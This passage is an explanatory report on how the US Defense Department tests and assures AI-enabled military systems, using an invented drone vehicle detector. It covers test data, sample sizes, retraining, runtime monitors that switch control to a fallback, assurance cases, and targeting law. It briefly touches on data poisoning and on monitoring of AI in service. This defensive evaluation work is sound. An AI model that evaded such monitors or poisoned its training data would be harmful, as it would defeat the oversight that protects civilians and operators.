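The binding document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational testing and live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is, for both secret and open programmes. It concentrates on supervised learning, the method behind the vehicle detector, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error towards a goal) until test procedures for them mature. It therefore gives no instructions for testing a language model that writes reports on the marked vehicles.

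The manual makes some testing requirements mandatory and leaves others optional. A program manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and the test organisation must withhold its own test data. The written test strategy must describe how testers will evaluate the soldier and the software together. However, operational testing of the AI model by itself "may" include a list of suggested activities. For programmes on a central oversight list, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve any exception.

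The manual sets neither a maximum error rate nor a minimum number of trials, leaving both to each programme's requirements and test plans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* criticises the Pentagon for lacking standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. One limit for every system would make little sense, but without any common benchmark, two offices could buy nearly identical vehicle detectors and accept very different error rates.

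The Department of Defense published two advisory guidebooks for developmental testers in 2025. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which states that it "is not a directive", followed in September. The autonomous systems guidebook covers systems that act physically in the world and excludes decision aids that do not. CDAO also offers four frameworks for writing a test strategy, announced in May 2024 (CDAO, 2024).

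| Document | Status | Does it cover the vehicle-marking software? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding, for operational and live fire testing | Yes |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | Advice, for developmental testing | Yes |
| Guidebook on autonomous systems | Advice, mainly for developmental testing | No, unless engineers let the software steer the drone |
| CDAO's four frameworks | Advice, for people who write or assess test strategies | Yes |

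### From the model to the mission

CDAO's four frameworks cover the model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and its operation in a mission. *Testing and Evaluation*, CDAO's web page for offices preparing to use AI, still links to all four.

Testers feed the model data and score its output. The manual requires a test strategy to include three scores, and the drone example shows why one is not enough. On the invented day with 2,000 civilian vehicles and 20 military ones, the software correctly marked 18 vehicles as military and wrongly marked 20. Its recall, the share of military vehicles it found, was 18/20, or 90%. Its precision, the share of marks that were right, was 18/38, or 47%. Its accuracy, the share of all vehicles it classified correctly, was 1,998/2,020, or 98.9%. A program that never marked anything would find no military vehicles but have an accuracy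 of 99.0%.

A contract that rewards the wrong measure of performance can produce a bad system. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose developer is paid to catch every attack. The developer would then penalise missed attacks so heavily in training that the detector could raise too many false alarms to be usable. A drone contractor with a bonus for finding launchers would likewise have an incentive to build a system that marks lorries as launchers.

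For integration, CDAO recommends adding the AI to a stable system in small steps and testing after each one, because a model that works alone may fail as part of a larger system. A dirty lens might cause a failure, and so might compressing the model to fit on a drone's small computer. The manual lists compression among the effects that testers should consider.

CDAO's framework on human use covers 13 topics, including workload, trust, and whether soldiers know the system's limits. It advises testers to evaluate training with representative soldiers rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. According to the framework, testers have no off-the-shelf way to measure a system's explainability.

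At the operational level, testers evaluate the whole system under realistic mission conditions. CDAO wants some of that realism much earlier, since a fault that appears only in the last test is expensive to fix. The manual requires evaluating the model together with the other components and the human operator. A model card, by contrast, mostly reports how the model performed alone.

### Test data that the contractor has not seen

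The Department of Defense distinguishes four sets of data because developers who know the test data can train a model to pass the test. Developers use a training set to teach the model and a validation set to adjust it. They share a test set with the testers so that both sides can score the finished model in the same way. Testers keep an independent test set to themselves, and it may not contain any items from the other three.

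The independent test set should represent real operations and include inputs unlike anything in training. If the drone's contractor collected its footage over one desert range, the testers might film different lorries over farmland, in rain, with a few corrupted frames. New footage from the same range would satisfy the rule against shared items but repeat the same sand and light. The Department of Defense also warns that if the test data is too different from the training data, the model may fail without testers learning much from it. Researchers are still working on ways to measure that difference, so testers have to rely on expert judgment.

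A manual can require a program manager to give testers the training data, but the manager may not own it. Standard contract wording on "data" may not cover training data, and wording on "software" may not cover the learned model. The guidebook recommends that testers explain early why they need both, while the program office can still negotiate the contract.

Manual 5000.101 requires every test strategy to include data cards and model cards, which come from civilian AI, though another paragraph in the manual calls for such documents only "as necessary". The developmental guidebook lists the cards as a best practice and cites Mitchell and colleagues' original proposal. Testers use the cards to decide what to test. If the drone's data card lists little footage of vehicles under snow, they can schedule flights over snow.

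The guidebook also treats a detailed model card as a good sign about the contractor. It probably is one while few contractors write them, but it may become less reliable once contractors know that testers look for it, because a detailed card is much easier to produce than a good detector. In any case, the developer writes the card, so its numbers are unverified until testers check them.

These documents contain two more borrowings from civilian practice. The guidebook organises testers' work on risk under the "map", "measure" and "manage" functions of the NIST framework. It leaves out "govern", presumably because testers do not run the organisation. The manual requires the test strategy to demonstrate alignment with the five ethical principles and refers readers to the RAI Toolkit "for specifics", although the toolkit leaves each team to choose its own measures and thresholds.

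### Which conditions to test

Testers might care about terrain (desert, farmland or town), light (day or night), three flying heights, dust or clear air, and whether the vehicle is moving or parked. These conditions make 72 combinations, more than any programme will test thoroughly.

Testers usually respond with a designed experiment. They fly a subset of the combinations, chosen to separate the effect of each factor from the others, and fit a statistical model to the results. They use the model to predict performance in the combinations they didn't fly. A related method, combinatorial testing, helps them find problems that arise when particular settings are combined. Nine well-chosen combinations out of the 72 are enough to include every pair of settings, such as night with dust.

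These methods work well for aircraft and artillery, whose performance mostly changes smoothly and where engineers can use physics to predict exceptions, such as those near the speed of sound. Engineers can't rely on this with learned software. The Department of Defense cautions that a tiny change in the input can change the output completely, and that failures may be scattered across the whole range of conditions. A detector that does well at 1,000 and 2,000 metres could fail at 1,500, so designed experiments tend to make such software look more predictable than it is.

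The guidebook recommends two kinds of tests. Testers can estimate average performance with a designed experiment, and separately search for the worst case by using each result to choose the next test. In some cases, mathematicians can also calculate a limit on how large a model's error can be. The manual separately requires testing against deliberate deception and data poisoning.

If testers search for images that fool the detector and find 40, they learn a lot about how it fails but not how often. To measure an error rate, testers need a sample of vehicles that represents what the drone will encounter.

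### How many clean trials are enough

The earlier result for 300 vehicles follows from a general rule. If the software's true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%. For small p:

upper bound ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show a rate below 1%, the testers need 299 civilian vehicles and no false marks, because the exact calculation is ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

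That result applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If the testers want the same assurance separately for desert, farmland and town, by day and by night, they need 6 × 299 = 1,794 vehicles. If they spread 299 vehicles over the six conditions, each gets about 50, and finding no errors in one condition shows only that the error rate there is below about 6%. Software that wrongly marked 3% of vehicles in farmland at night, and none anywhere else, would pass this smaller test about one time in five.

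Allowing no errors also makes good software likely to fail. A detector with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the permitted rate, has only a 17% chance of getting through 1,794 vehicles without a false mark (0.999^1794 ≈ 0.17). Testers can allow one error in each condition if they raise the number of vehicles per condition from 299 to 473. The same detector then has about a 60% chance of passing all six conditions.

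| What the testers want to show, at 95% confidence | Errors allowed | Civilian vehicles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1%, averaged over one mix of conditions | None | 299 |
| Below 1% in each of six conditions | None | 1,794 |
| Below 1% in each of six conditions | One per condition | 2,838 |
| Below 0.1% in each of six conditions | None | 17,970 |

Trials must be independent to count separately. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 300 pictures of one lorry in ten seconds, but these amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials. Using more drones doesn't help much either. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, says machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly all at once. If five such drones wrongly mark the same lorry, they have in effect made one mistake, which the whole fleet would make in service.

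Testing the operator takes longer. To show that operators accept fewer than 5% of wrong marks, testers need to see them reject 59 wrong marks in a row. If the drone wrongly marks 1% of civilian vehicles, it would have to pass about 5,900 of them to make 59 wrong marks. Testers could save time by planting false marks, but an operator who sees one every few minutes will soon become more suspicious than an operator on a quiet patrol.

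### When the model changes

All of these trials are evidence about one version of the software. If the contractor retrains the detector on winter footage, all its learned parameters change, and it may now fail on a lorry in the desert that it used to get right. Strictly, none of the earlier trials count towards the new version.

Retesting the model alone is manageable. Testers can build a harness, a program that feeds stored images to the detector and records its output, and use it to repeat the test on 1,794 vehicles with little effort. A harness cannot repeat the flights or the trials with tired operators. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025), which does research for the Pentagon, found that a harness for a standard classifier is fairly straightforward to build. Harnesses for generative AI and for whole systems, including the people in them, need more research.

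Repeated testing also makes a passing result weaker evidence. If a contractor submitted ten versions, each with a true error rate of exactly 1%, and each was tested on 299 new vehicles, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would be about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Reusing the same vehicles doesn't solve the problem, because every result the contractor sees reveals a little about the secret test set. The manual advises expanding the independent set over time, which helps if someone pays for new footage.

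Some changes leave part of the earlier evidence valid. If engineers raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 without changing the model, the software can't make more marks than before, so the earlier limit on false marks still holds. But testers have to measure missed launchers again, because the earlier results for those no longer hold.

The Department of Defense requires operational test plans to identify how performance has changed, how the changes relate to earlier testing, and what retesting is needed after each round of training, but it doesn't require every test to be repeated. CDAO's integration framework recommends testing a component again after retraining. Each programme has to decide how much of the earlier test evidence still applies, and the Pentagon's later 30-day target for deploying new models leaves little time for that decision.

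### What simulation can replace

Testers can run more trials by using simulation. Manual 5000.101 requires the test strategy to include simulation, particularly for rare and dangerous conditions, and a plan to show that the simulation is realistic. Testers often mix real and simulated parts. For example, a real operator might watch a screen that combines live video with computer-generated convoys.

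However, 10,000 error-free trials in a simulator put an upper bound on the error rate only in that simulator. If the simulated dust is wrong, the trials are weak evidence of how the system will perform in real dust. According to the developmental guidebook, CDAO considers simulations not yet ready for testing AI under mission conditions, and expects that simulation models the Pentagon has already approved for conventional systems will need approval again.

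DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, built dogfighting software that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. It then put the software in a real aircraft with a test pilot on board who could switch it off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports what happened, as told by Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Wallin said that many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers were the reasons the test pilots shut the software off; nobody had modelled what a pilot in the cockpit would tolerate.

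### A simpler monitor that takes over

Because testers can't find every failure beforehand, engineers can add a safeguard that works during the mission, called runtime assurance. They pair the learned model with a less capable but more dependable alternative. A decision module checks each input and output as it arrives. If the input is an image, the module might test whether it resembles the training data, or whether a slight change to it would reverse the model's answer. If the checks suggest the model is unreliable, the module switches to the alternative.

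On an autonomous supply drone, the alternative might be a plain autopilot that circles or returns to base. On the surveillance drone, it would probably be the operator searching the video unaided while the marking was off.

Runtime assurance requires additional testing. The Department of Defense advises testers to verify that the monitor detects problems in real time, that control switches promptly to the alternative and back, and that the alternative can carry out the mission. They should also look for harmful interactions between the parts and check that the platform has enough power and cooling. If the alternative is a person, they need to consider that person's fatigue, attention and response time.

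Suppose the drone's monitor catches 80% of false marks. On a day with 20 false marks, it catches 16 and leaves four on the screen. Suppose it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,980 civilian vehicles, which the software classified correctly. That adds 99 vehicles, so the operator now has 115 to examine without help. Whether this is an improvement depends on how busy the operator is.

It would be hard to establish that a monitor catches 80% of errors, because it can only be tested on the errors that occur. With an error rate of 1%, a test on 299 civilian vehicles would produce about three errors.

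Neither guidebook requires runtime assurance. The manual comes closest by requiring test organisations to support monitoring of systems in service, for example through automatic alerts or a return to an earlier version or safer mode.

### Testing after units have the system

Traditional operational testing leads up to a decision to buy and then largely stops, but the Department of Defense now expects it to continue. A program manager must set criteria in advance for when a system in service goes back for more tests. Testers must help detect drift, a change in the incoming data that can make the software perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Drift can occur, for example, when the enemy buys new lorries or the unit moves to another country.

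CDAO advises starting with a limited release to selected users and setting performance levels that trigger action. The drone's performance is hard to measure in the field because nobody there knows the right answers, but the team could track how often operators dismiss a mark. If the share rises from half to three-quarters, something has probably gone wrong with the software. If it falls to a tenth, the software may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking. These records will not include launchers that the software missed.

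The program manager still has to find the money for monitoring, which offices seldom set aside when the Defense Innovation Unit looked in 2022.

### An outside study and a reply

CNAS published Wallin's *Safe and Effective* in March 2025, three months after the manual took effect. The study examines how the Pentagon tests these systems throughout their life, from engineering to live testing. Its executive summary makes recommendations but gives no figures on how often current tests miss faults, so the study is more useful for identifying gaps in testing than for measuring their size.

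Wallin recommends that the offices that write responsible AI policy work with engineers on measures that testers can apply, and names "equitability" as a principle that needs translating into performance parameters. For the drone, this might mean a limit on how much more often the software marks one community's pickups than another's. The manual's reference to the toolkit lacks such a measure.

Wallin also recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not encounter "hidden AI". In Wallin's view, the Pentagon should choose systems for extra scrutiny based on the features that make them hard to test, since broad definitions of AI include old and well-understood software. It should also provide common, validated simulation tools to testers and contractors, who otherwise build their own. Operators should join developers early, and program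 offices should keep revising their performance measures with testers and operators as the mission changes. Safety rules on test ranges could also change, because a crash endangers fewer people when no crew is aboard.

At the study's launch, Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the department "is not well postured yet" to test AI, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He also said that nobody in the world tests better than the American services when software develops linearly, with an upgrade every couple of years. But AI may need updates within hours or days, especially in a war, when an enemy is working to defeat it. Shanahan suggested that some testing might move to individual units, where people with a special qualification would do it, because a central test facility would be too slow.

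This would suit some tests better than others. A squadron could run a new detector against stored images overnight, but it would have more trouble keeping those images secret from the contractor's engineers working beside it, or finding operators not already used to the old version.

Shanahan was a consultant by then, and no test office seems to have responded publicly to the study. But the guidebook on autonomous systems, published six months later, recommends continuous testing, extensive simulation and assurance cases. Wallin worried instead that the Pentagon would get "bogged down in process" by testing an AI system for personnel paperwork as if it were a weapon.

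## How does evidence become a decision to field a system?

Suppose testers report that the vehicle detector wrongly marked none of 299 civilian vehicles over desert by day. The commander who decides whether units should use it also needs to know whether the traffic in the test was like the traffic where the drone will fly, and whether operators will catch the mistakes that remain. An assurance case is a written argument that leads from evidence, such as this test result, to a conclusion about whether a system is fit to use.

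In this example, the team claims that the software wrongly marks fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles. The context is desert, daylight and a certain range of heights, so the claim does not cover snow. The evidence is the result for the 299 vehicles. The argument is that this result supports the claim because the vehicles were a fair sample of local traffic, the trials were independent, and nobody has changed the software since.

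A good case also lists the known counter-evidence. Imagine that on another flight the software marked 4 of 30 water tankers as possible rocket launchers, a rate of 13%. If tankers make up 2% of the 2,000 civilian vehicles that the drone passes in a day, the software would wrongly mark only about five of them. The overall rate could therefore stay under the claimed limit of 1%, even though the rate for tankers is 13 times that limit. The team could retrain the software on tankers, or leave the problem unfixed and tell the commander about it. Excluding tankers from the context would not help much, because they use the same roads as other vehicles.

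### The Pentagon's claims-based framework

In April 2025 Kapusta and colleagues published a process for building such cases in the Pentagon. They wanted one argument to draw together reviews that are now conducted separately. In their example of what separate reviews can miss, a robot passes both its security and safety reviews even though a doctored image could make it move dangerously. The security testers look for familiar software flaws but don't ask whether such an image could fool the model. The safety board confirms that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable, without realising that the image could cause dangerous movement.

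A team prepares in eight steps:

1. Open an assurance plan, with objectives, resources and a timeline.
2. Describe the mission need.
3. Document the system, including its users, its expected uses and foreseeable misuse.
4. Document the AI in particular: the models, the data, how people and other systems interact with it, and who is accountable.
5. Break the top claim into smaller claims.
6. Decide what evidence the claims require, and how reviewers will accept the case.
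7. Complete the plan with activities, roles and dates.
8. Write the rules for monitoring, changes and incidents once the system is in use.

For every system, the top claim is that the system meets the paper's definition of assurance. The sixth step is probably the most valuable, because the team commits to a standard before it has any results. A drone team that has written down a 1% limit cannot quietly raise it to 2% after a bad week of flying. The process lets the team repeat earlier steps and revise the limit, however, so reviewers need to see the old versions.

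In the second phase, the team plans an assessment, carries it out, analyses the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked. An assessment can be a flight test, an audit or a survey of operators. Reviewers then examine the case, and the last step is to get it accepted. Kapusta and colleagues tell teams to repeat this phase until the case is accepted, and include no step for giving up on a system. This is a gap, because a contractor who submits enough versions will eventually get a bad one accepted by luck.

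The third phase lasts as long as units use the system. The team monitors performance, gathers other information such as operators' complaints and new regulations, and reviews all of it. It controls which version each unit has, keeps stakeholders informed, and deals with incidents and new risks. It reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone discovers an unanticipated risk. It also keeps its plans up to date and does the other work they require, such as retraining operators. Acceptance is conditional on all this work, so a detector that nobody monitors loses its assurance even if its software has not changed.

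Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. Two commanders could therefore read the same case for the detector and reach different decisions. Both decisions could be reasonable, because the risk they weigh includes how poorly anyone understands that risk. For example, one commander might refuse to field the detector solely because nobody has flown it at dusk.

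The process does not set any level of performance or risk, and it leaves most methods and all roles to the developer's organisation. This lets a team add it to existing safety, cybersecurity and test procedures and reuse their paperwork. But it also means developers set the criteria that other people use to express confidence in their work. The paper acknowledges that programmes need more detail before they can apply the process.

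### A small case for the vehicle detector

For the drone, the top claim might be: "When a trained operator watches one drone over desert in daylight, the marking software helps units find rocket launchers without unacceptable danger to civilians, for as long as they use it." The team splits this into claims about recognition, operator use, limits of use and monitoring, and keeps splitting them until each needs only one kind of support. All the figures are invented.

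| Branch | Supporting claim | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The team has listed civilian vehicles that resemble launchers | Toolkit answer |
| Recognition | The software wrongly marks fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles | Test results |
| Recognition | The software finds at least 80% of military vehicles | Test results |
| Operator use | Training covers the software's known mistakes | Toolkit answer |
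| Operator use | Operators accept fewer than 5% of wrong marks on a normal shift | Test results |
| Limits of use | Units have the permitted conditions in writing | Toolkit answer |
| Limits of use | The software warns the operator outside those conditions | Test results |
| Limits of use | Using the marks to help choose targets is lawful | Legal judgement |
| Limits of use | The launchers found are worth the remaining danger to civilians | Command judgement |
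| Monitoring | A named engineer has the job of reviewing dismissed marks every week | Toolkit answer |
| Monitoring | That review would reveal a doubling of wrong marks within a month | Test results |
| Monitoring | A named commander will withdraw the software if that happens | Command judgement |

The argument has to join these claims together. With 2,000 civilian vehicles a day, an error rate of 1% produces 20 wrong marks. If operators accept 5% of them, the commander receives one false report a day:

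2,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1

Requiring a second source of information before anyone reports a lorry would reduce the number of false reports, but nobody has measured by how much. A commander can weigh one false report a day, or about 30 a month, against the launchers found. The two percentages are much harder to judge separately.

The multiplication is valid only if the testers measured the 5% on the kind of mistakes the software makes. If they planted false marks on family cars, operators would have rejected nearly all of them. The software's own mistakes will mostly involve vehicles that look like launchers, which may fool people too. If operators accept 40% of those, the commander receives eight false reports a day instead of one, even though every test result in the case is accurate.

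The legal claim is unsettled for a different reason. Lawyers disagree on whether software that only recommends counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a wider definition, under which software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike would be a weapon system in its own right. The marking program does only part of this, so a lawyer would have to decide whether it counts. More test flights would not settle that question, or how much danger to civilians a commander should accept to find a launcher.

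### What a completed questionnaire contributes

The main objection to self-assessment is that a completed questionnaire shows that a team considered a risk, but not how large the risk is. Four of the drone's 12 claims depend on toolkit answers, and the team could give the same four answers whether its software wrongly marked 10% of civilian vehicles or 0.1%. With the same operators, the commander would receive ten false reports a day at the 10% error rate and one every ten days at 0.1%.

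Some of the answers are also weaker than they look. A team can truthfully write that a named engineer will review dismissed marks every week. This shows that the engineer has the job now, but the engineer may be working on something else within months.

Defenders can reply that the records help testers decide where to look. For example, an hour spent on the questionnaire might reveal more about how the software handles tankers than a week of flying. If someone on the team writes down early that tankers resemble launchers, testers can go and find 30 tankers. Without that note, a random sample of 299 vehicles would include only about six tankers, and software that wrongly marks 13% of tankers would have a 42% chance of marking none of the six (0.867^6 ≈ 0.42).

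The records also make decisions traceable. After a strike on a tanker, investigators could use them to find out whether the team had known about the problem, who decided against retraining and who accepted the risk. Without them, investigators might never learn whether the danger was unforeseen or knowingly accepted.

Both points are sound, but they depend on testers reading the answers and someone keeping them. A commander with only the questionnaire would still have no basis for accepting the top claim.

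### How a case can mislead

An assurance case encourages confirmation bias because the team starts with the conclusion that the system is safe, and so tends to notice the evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, the older form of assurance case that deals only with safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe anyway, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

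The definition that Kapusta and colleagues use allows the same mistake. They describe an assurance case as an argument "demonstrating that an assurance claim" is true, and they don't require it to include evidence against the claim. They do ask teams to analyse problems and consider improvements, but they don't explicitly instruct a team that finds the tanker problem and decides that retraining costs too much to put the tankers in the case. One remedy is to require a list of unresolved counter-evidence beside each claim. Another is to give an outside reviewer the job of defeating the argument, with enough time and access to do it.

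Confidence in separate claims is also difficult to combine. If an official were 95% sure of each of 12 claims about the drone, the chance that all 12 were true would be 54% if the claims were independent (0.95^12). Depending on how the claims were related, the chance could be anywhere from 40% (1 − 12 × 0.05) to 95%.

In practice, nobody has those 12 numbers. The 95% in a test report describes how often the statistical method gives a correct bound, which is not the same as being 95% sure about this particular detector. The claim that using the marks is lawful has no obvious percentage. The official must also consider whether the team has forgotten a thirteenth claim, for instance that the map coordinates sent with each mark are correct. Kapusta and colleagues require "sufficient confidence" but give no scale for it, so reviewers must use their own judgement. Judgement may be better than a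 made-up figure, but it makes two reviewers' decisions hard to compare.

### How much evidence is enough

The armed services appear to have the same difficulty with each other. Courtney (2026) writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that each service's test authority sets its own threshold for sufficient evidence, including the sample sizes it requires and the statistical methods it accepts. The paper is a Navy lieutenant's own analysis, presented at a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, and not a finding of the school. It cites no source for the claim about thresholds, though the Pentagon's testing manual does leave error rates and numbers of trials to individual programmes.

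Courtney accepts that a sonar classifier and an aircraft tracker need different assurance cases. Courtney's complaint is about similar systems with similar risks. If the Air Force had certified software that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy would evaluate it from scratch and would not even have to read the Air Force's case. Similarly, one service might accept the vehicle detector after 299 clean trials over mixed terrain, while another required 1,794 across six conditions.

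Starting again is slow, as Courtney estimates that authorising software on a service's network takes three to six months or longer. In a January 2026 memorandum, however, the Secretary of War called for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of release. The memorandum also created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The testing manual is departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time and gives the services no standing way to accept each other's evidence.

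Courtney proposes a joint certification board with three tiers:

| Tier | Systems | Process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office tools, such as chatbots and document summaries | Automated scans and benchmarks within 72 hours |
| 2 | Mission support, such as intelligence analysis aids and predictive maintenance | A 15-day review by the receiving service of a model another service has certified |
| 3 | Safety-critical AI, such as autonomous weapons and targeting | A full assurance case, accepted by a joint authority |

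Matching the work to the risk is sensible, but the vehicle detector fits two tiers. As an intelligence analysis aid, it would need a 15-day review in a second service, but as a targeting aid it would need a full case. A program office in a hurry has reason to prefer the first description, so the rule for assigning tiers would matter more than anything done within them.

Each model would come with seven records: its model card, data card, training history, pre-trained components, software dependencies, security test results and licence terms. None of these covers trials with operators, so a service that received the detector with these records would learn a good deal about the model but very little about whether soldiers check its marks.

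Courtney expects the services to resist giving up their authority, and suggests returning it to them if the board misses its deadlines during its first 18 months. That would press the board to work on time, but it would also give members a reason to approve a doubtful case to meet a deadline. The paper contains no cost estimates. Congress may settle part of the matter first, since the defence act for 2026 requires a cross-functional team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. Courtney says the framework is due in June 2027.

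### Four terms in a presidential memorandum

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) in June 2026. It requires national security agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines each of these terms in one sentence.

| Term | Meaning in the memorandum | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | It performs as required, without failing, in given conditions | The software makes few wrong marks over desert by day |
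| Robust | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended ones | The marks are still useful over snow |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives | Engineers can retrain the software to distinguish tankers from launchers |
| Controllable | People can monitor its operation and results, and correct it | The team tracks dismissed marks and can withdraw the software |

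Reliability fits an assurance case well because the team has to state the conditions and the required performance. Robustness fits less well because the drone's case covers desert in daylight, while the memorandum also calls for evidence of performance outside the intended conditions. The team would have to test the detector over snow even though units are not supposed to use it there. This is reasonable because units will sometimes fly where they should not, but the White House does not specify how much performance the software must keep.

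The term "steerability" seems to be meant for language models. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), explains it as "steerable to the commander's intent", but the memorandum's definition does not mention a commander. The difference matters for the drone because a commander could ask for a higher threshold and get fewer marks without anyone altering the model's internal behaviour.

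None of the four terms corresponds to "equitable" or "traceable" in the Pentagon's principles. Elsewhere in the memorandum, the White House prohibits "ideological bias" and holds commanders accountable, but a detector that marks one community's pickups too often is not ideologically biased. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the other half of the essay with Nguyen, nevertheless sees more continuity than change from the Biden administration's policy.

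The White House set a 120-day deadline, 3 October 2026, for two documents. One is a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance from the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA. Its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of important AI systems, which are the usual aims of cybersecurity. A detector could meet all three aims and still mislabel tankers as launchers. The other document is a set of standardised methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which could come closer to providing a common standard of evidence.

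Neither document appears to be public as of early December 2026. The agencies may still have met the deadline, because the memorandum requires White House officials to review both documents before publication and allows for classified testing methods. For now, program offices outside that process have four definitions but no published method for showing that a system meets them.

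## Do civilian tools fit systems used to kill?

NIST and the other civilian bodies wrote their tools for products that should not hurt anyone. Under these tools, harm to people is a failure that a team should find, measure and reduce. Military engineers can't apply that rule as it stands, because a weapon is meant to harm some people and must spare others. An armed drone that kills the crew of an enemy rocket launcher, for example, has performed as its designers required, so it is reliable in the sense of the June 2026 presidential memorandum.

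The vehicle-marking software only draws boxes on a screen, but it does so to help a commander find people to attack. Several terms in the civilian tools do not work properly for software with that purpose.

### Harm, stakeholders, fairness and consent

A hiring program is always better if it harms fewer people, but a drone team that counted harm the same way would get its best score by never using the software. The team has to count three groups separately: enemy soldiers a unit meant to attack, civilians it knowingly put at risk in a lawful attack, and people it hit by mistake or unlawfully. Only the last group corresponds to "harm" in a civilian framework. The toolkit's sample limit of no risk of human harm, taken from DAGR, covers all three.

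The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current published text of Directive 3000.09, uses a narrower term than "harm". It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Engineers must reduce the risk of such engagements to an acceptable level, which does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". This term suits a weapon much better than "harm" does, but it depends on what the commander intended. If a commander knowingly orders a strike on a bus full of civilians and the missile hits the bus, the engagement was intended. A measure of unintended engagements might therefore not include the strike, even though the order is a crime.

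The term "affected stakeholder" also fits awkwardly. Enemy soldiers are the people a weapon affects most, and no team will ask them for their requirements. They still have rights, since it is unlawful to attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Civilians near the target are closer to the people NIST meant when it warned that those a system harms are often not its users. A team may be able to consult someone who speaks for these civilians, but the law protects them whether or not it does.

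In the model card literature, fairness mostly means comparing error rates between groups. A weapon has to treat soldiers and civilians differently, so this comparison is useful only between groups of civilians. Suppose the software wrongly marks 2% of civilian pickups as targets in one community and 6% in another, because a militia favours the model most common in the second community. The team could pass a simple fairness test by raising the first community's error rate to 6%, but this would put more people in danger.

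Consent hardly applies. The user is a soldier under orders, and the lorry driver is not a user. A shop can put up a notice that it uses face recognition and let customers go elsewhere, but a notice that a drone is searching a certain road would mainly help the launcher crews. The nearest equivalent in the law of war is the duty to warn civilians of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. Civilians who are warned can leave, but they have no say in whether the attack goes ahead.

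### What the law asks of an attacker

Commanders already have rules about whom they may harm. The central duties are distinction, proportionality and precaution, which Additional Protocol I sets out in detail. The United States disputes some of the protocol's wording but accepts these duties as part of the law of war.

Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A high score on pictures of military vehicles does not show that software can help with this, because "military vehicle" and "lawful target" are different categories. An army ambulance is a military vehicle but is normally protected from attack, while a farmer's lorry loaded with rockets may well be a lawful target. Software trained on images labelled by make and model would mark the ambulance and ignore the lorry even if it made no errors.

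Under the rule of proportionality, a commander may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose the software marks two identical launchers, each with a score of 0.93. One is in an empty field and about to fire on a town. The other has broken down beside a clinic. A commander could lawfully strike the first but probably not the second, despite their equal scores. Engineers can't solve this with a better threshold, because the law doesn't fix how much civilian harm destroying a launcher can justify.

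Precaution requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. Striking based on one mark would probably breach the duty if a second drone is ten minutes away and the launcher will stay in place, but it might not if the launcher is already firing.

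Testers can measure things that bear on these duties, such as the rate of false marks, the blast radius, or how long an operator spends on each mark. But a test result is an average over many vehicles, while the law applies to each attack separately, based on the information available to the commander at the time.

### Why 97% accuracy can mean 39%

Suppose the drone passes 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. The software finds 95% of the military vehicles, which is 19, and wrongly marks 3% of the other 980, which is about 29. It classifies about 970 of the 1,000 correctly, so the contractor can truthfully advertise 97% accuracy. But of the roughly 48 vehicles the operator sees marked, only 19, or about 39%, are military.

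The result depends heavily on the traffic. If m is the share of passing vehicles that are military:

share of marks that are right = 0.95m / (0.95m + 0.03(1 − m))

| Where the drone flies | Military share of traffic | Marks that are right |
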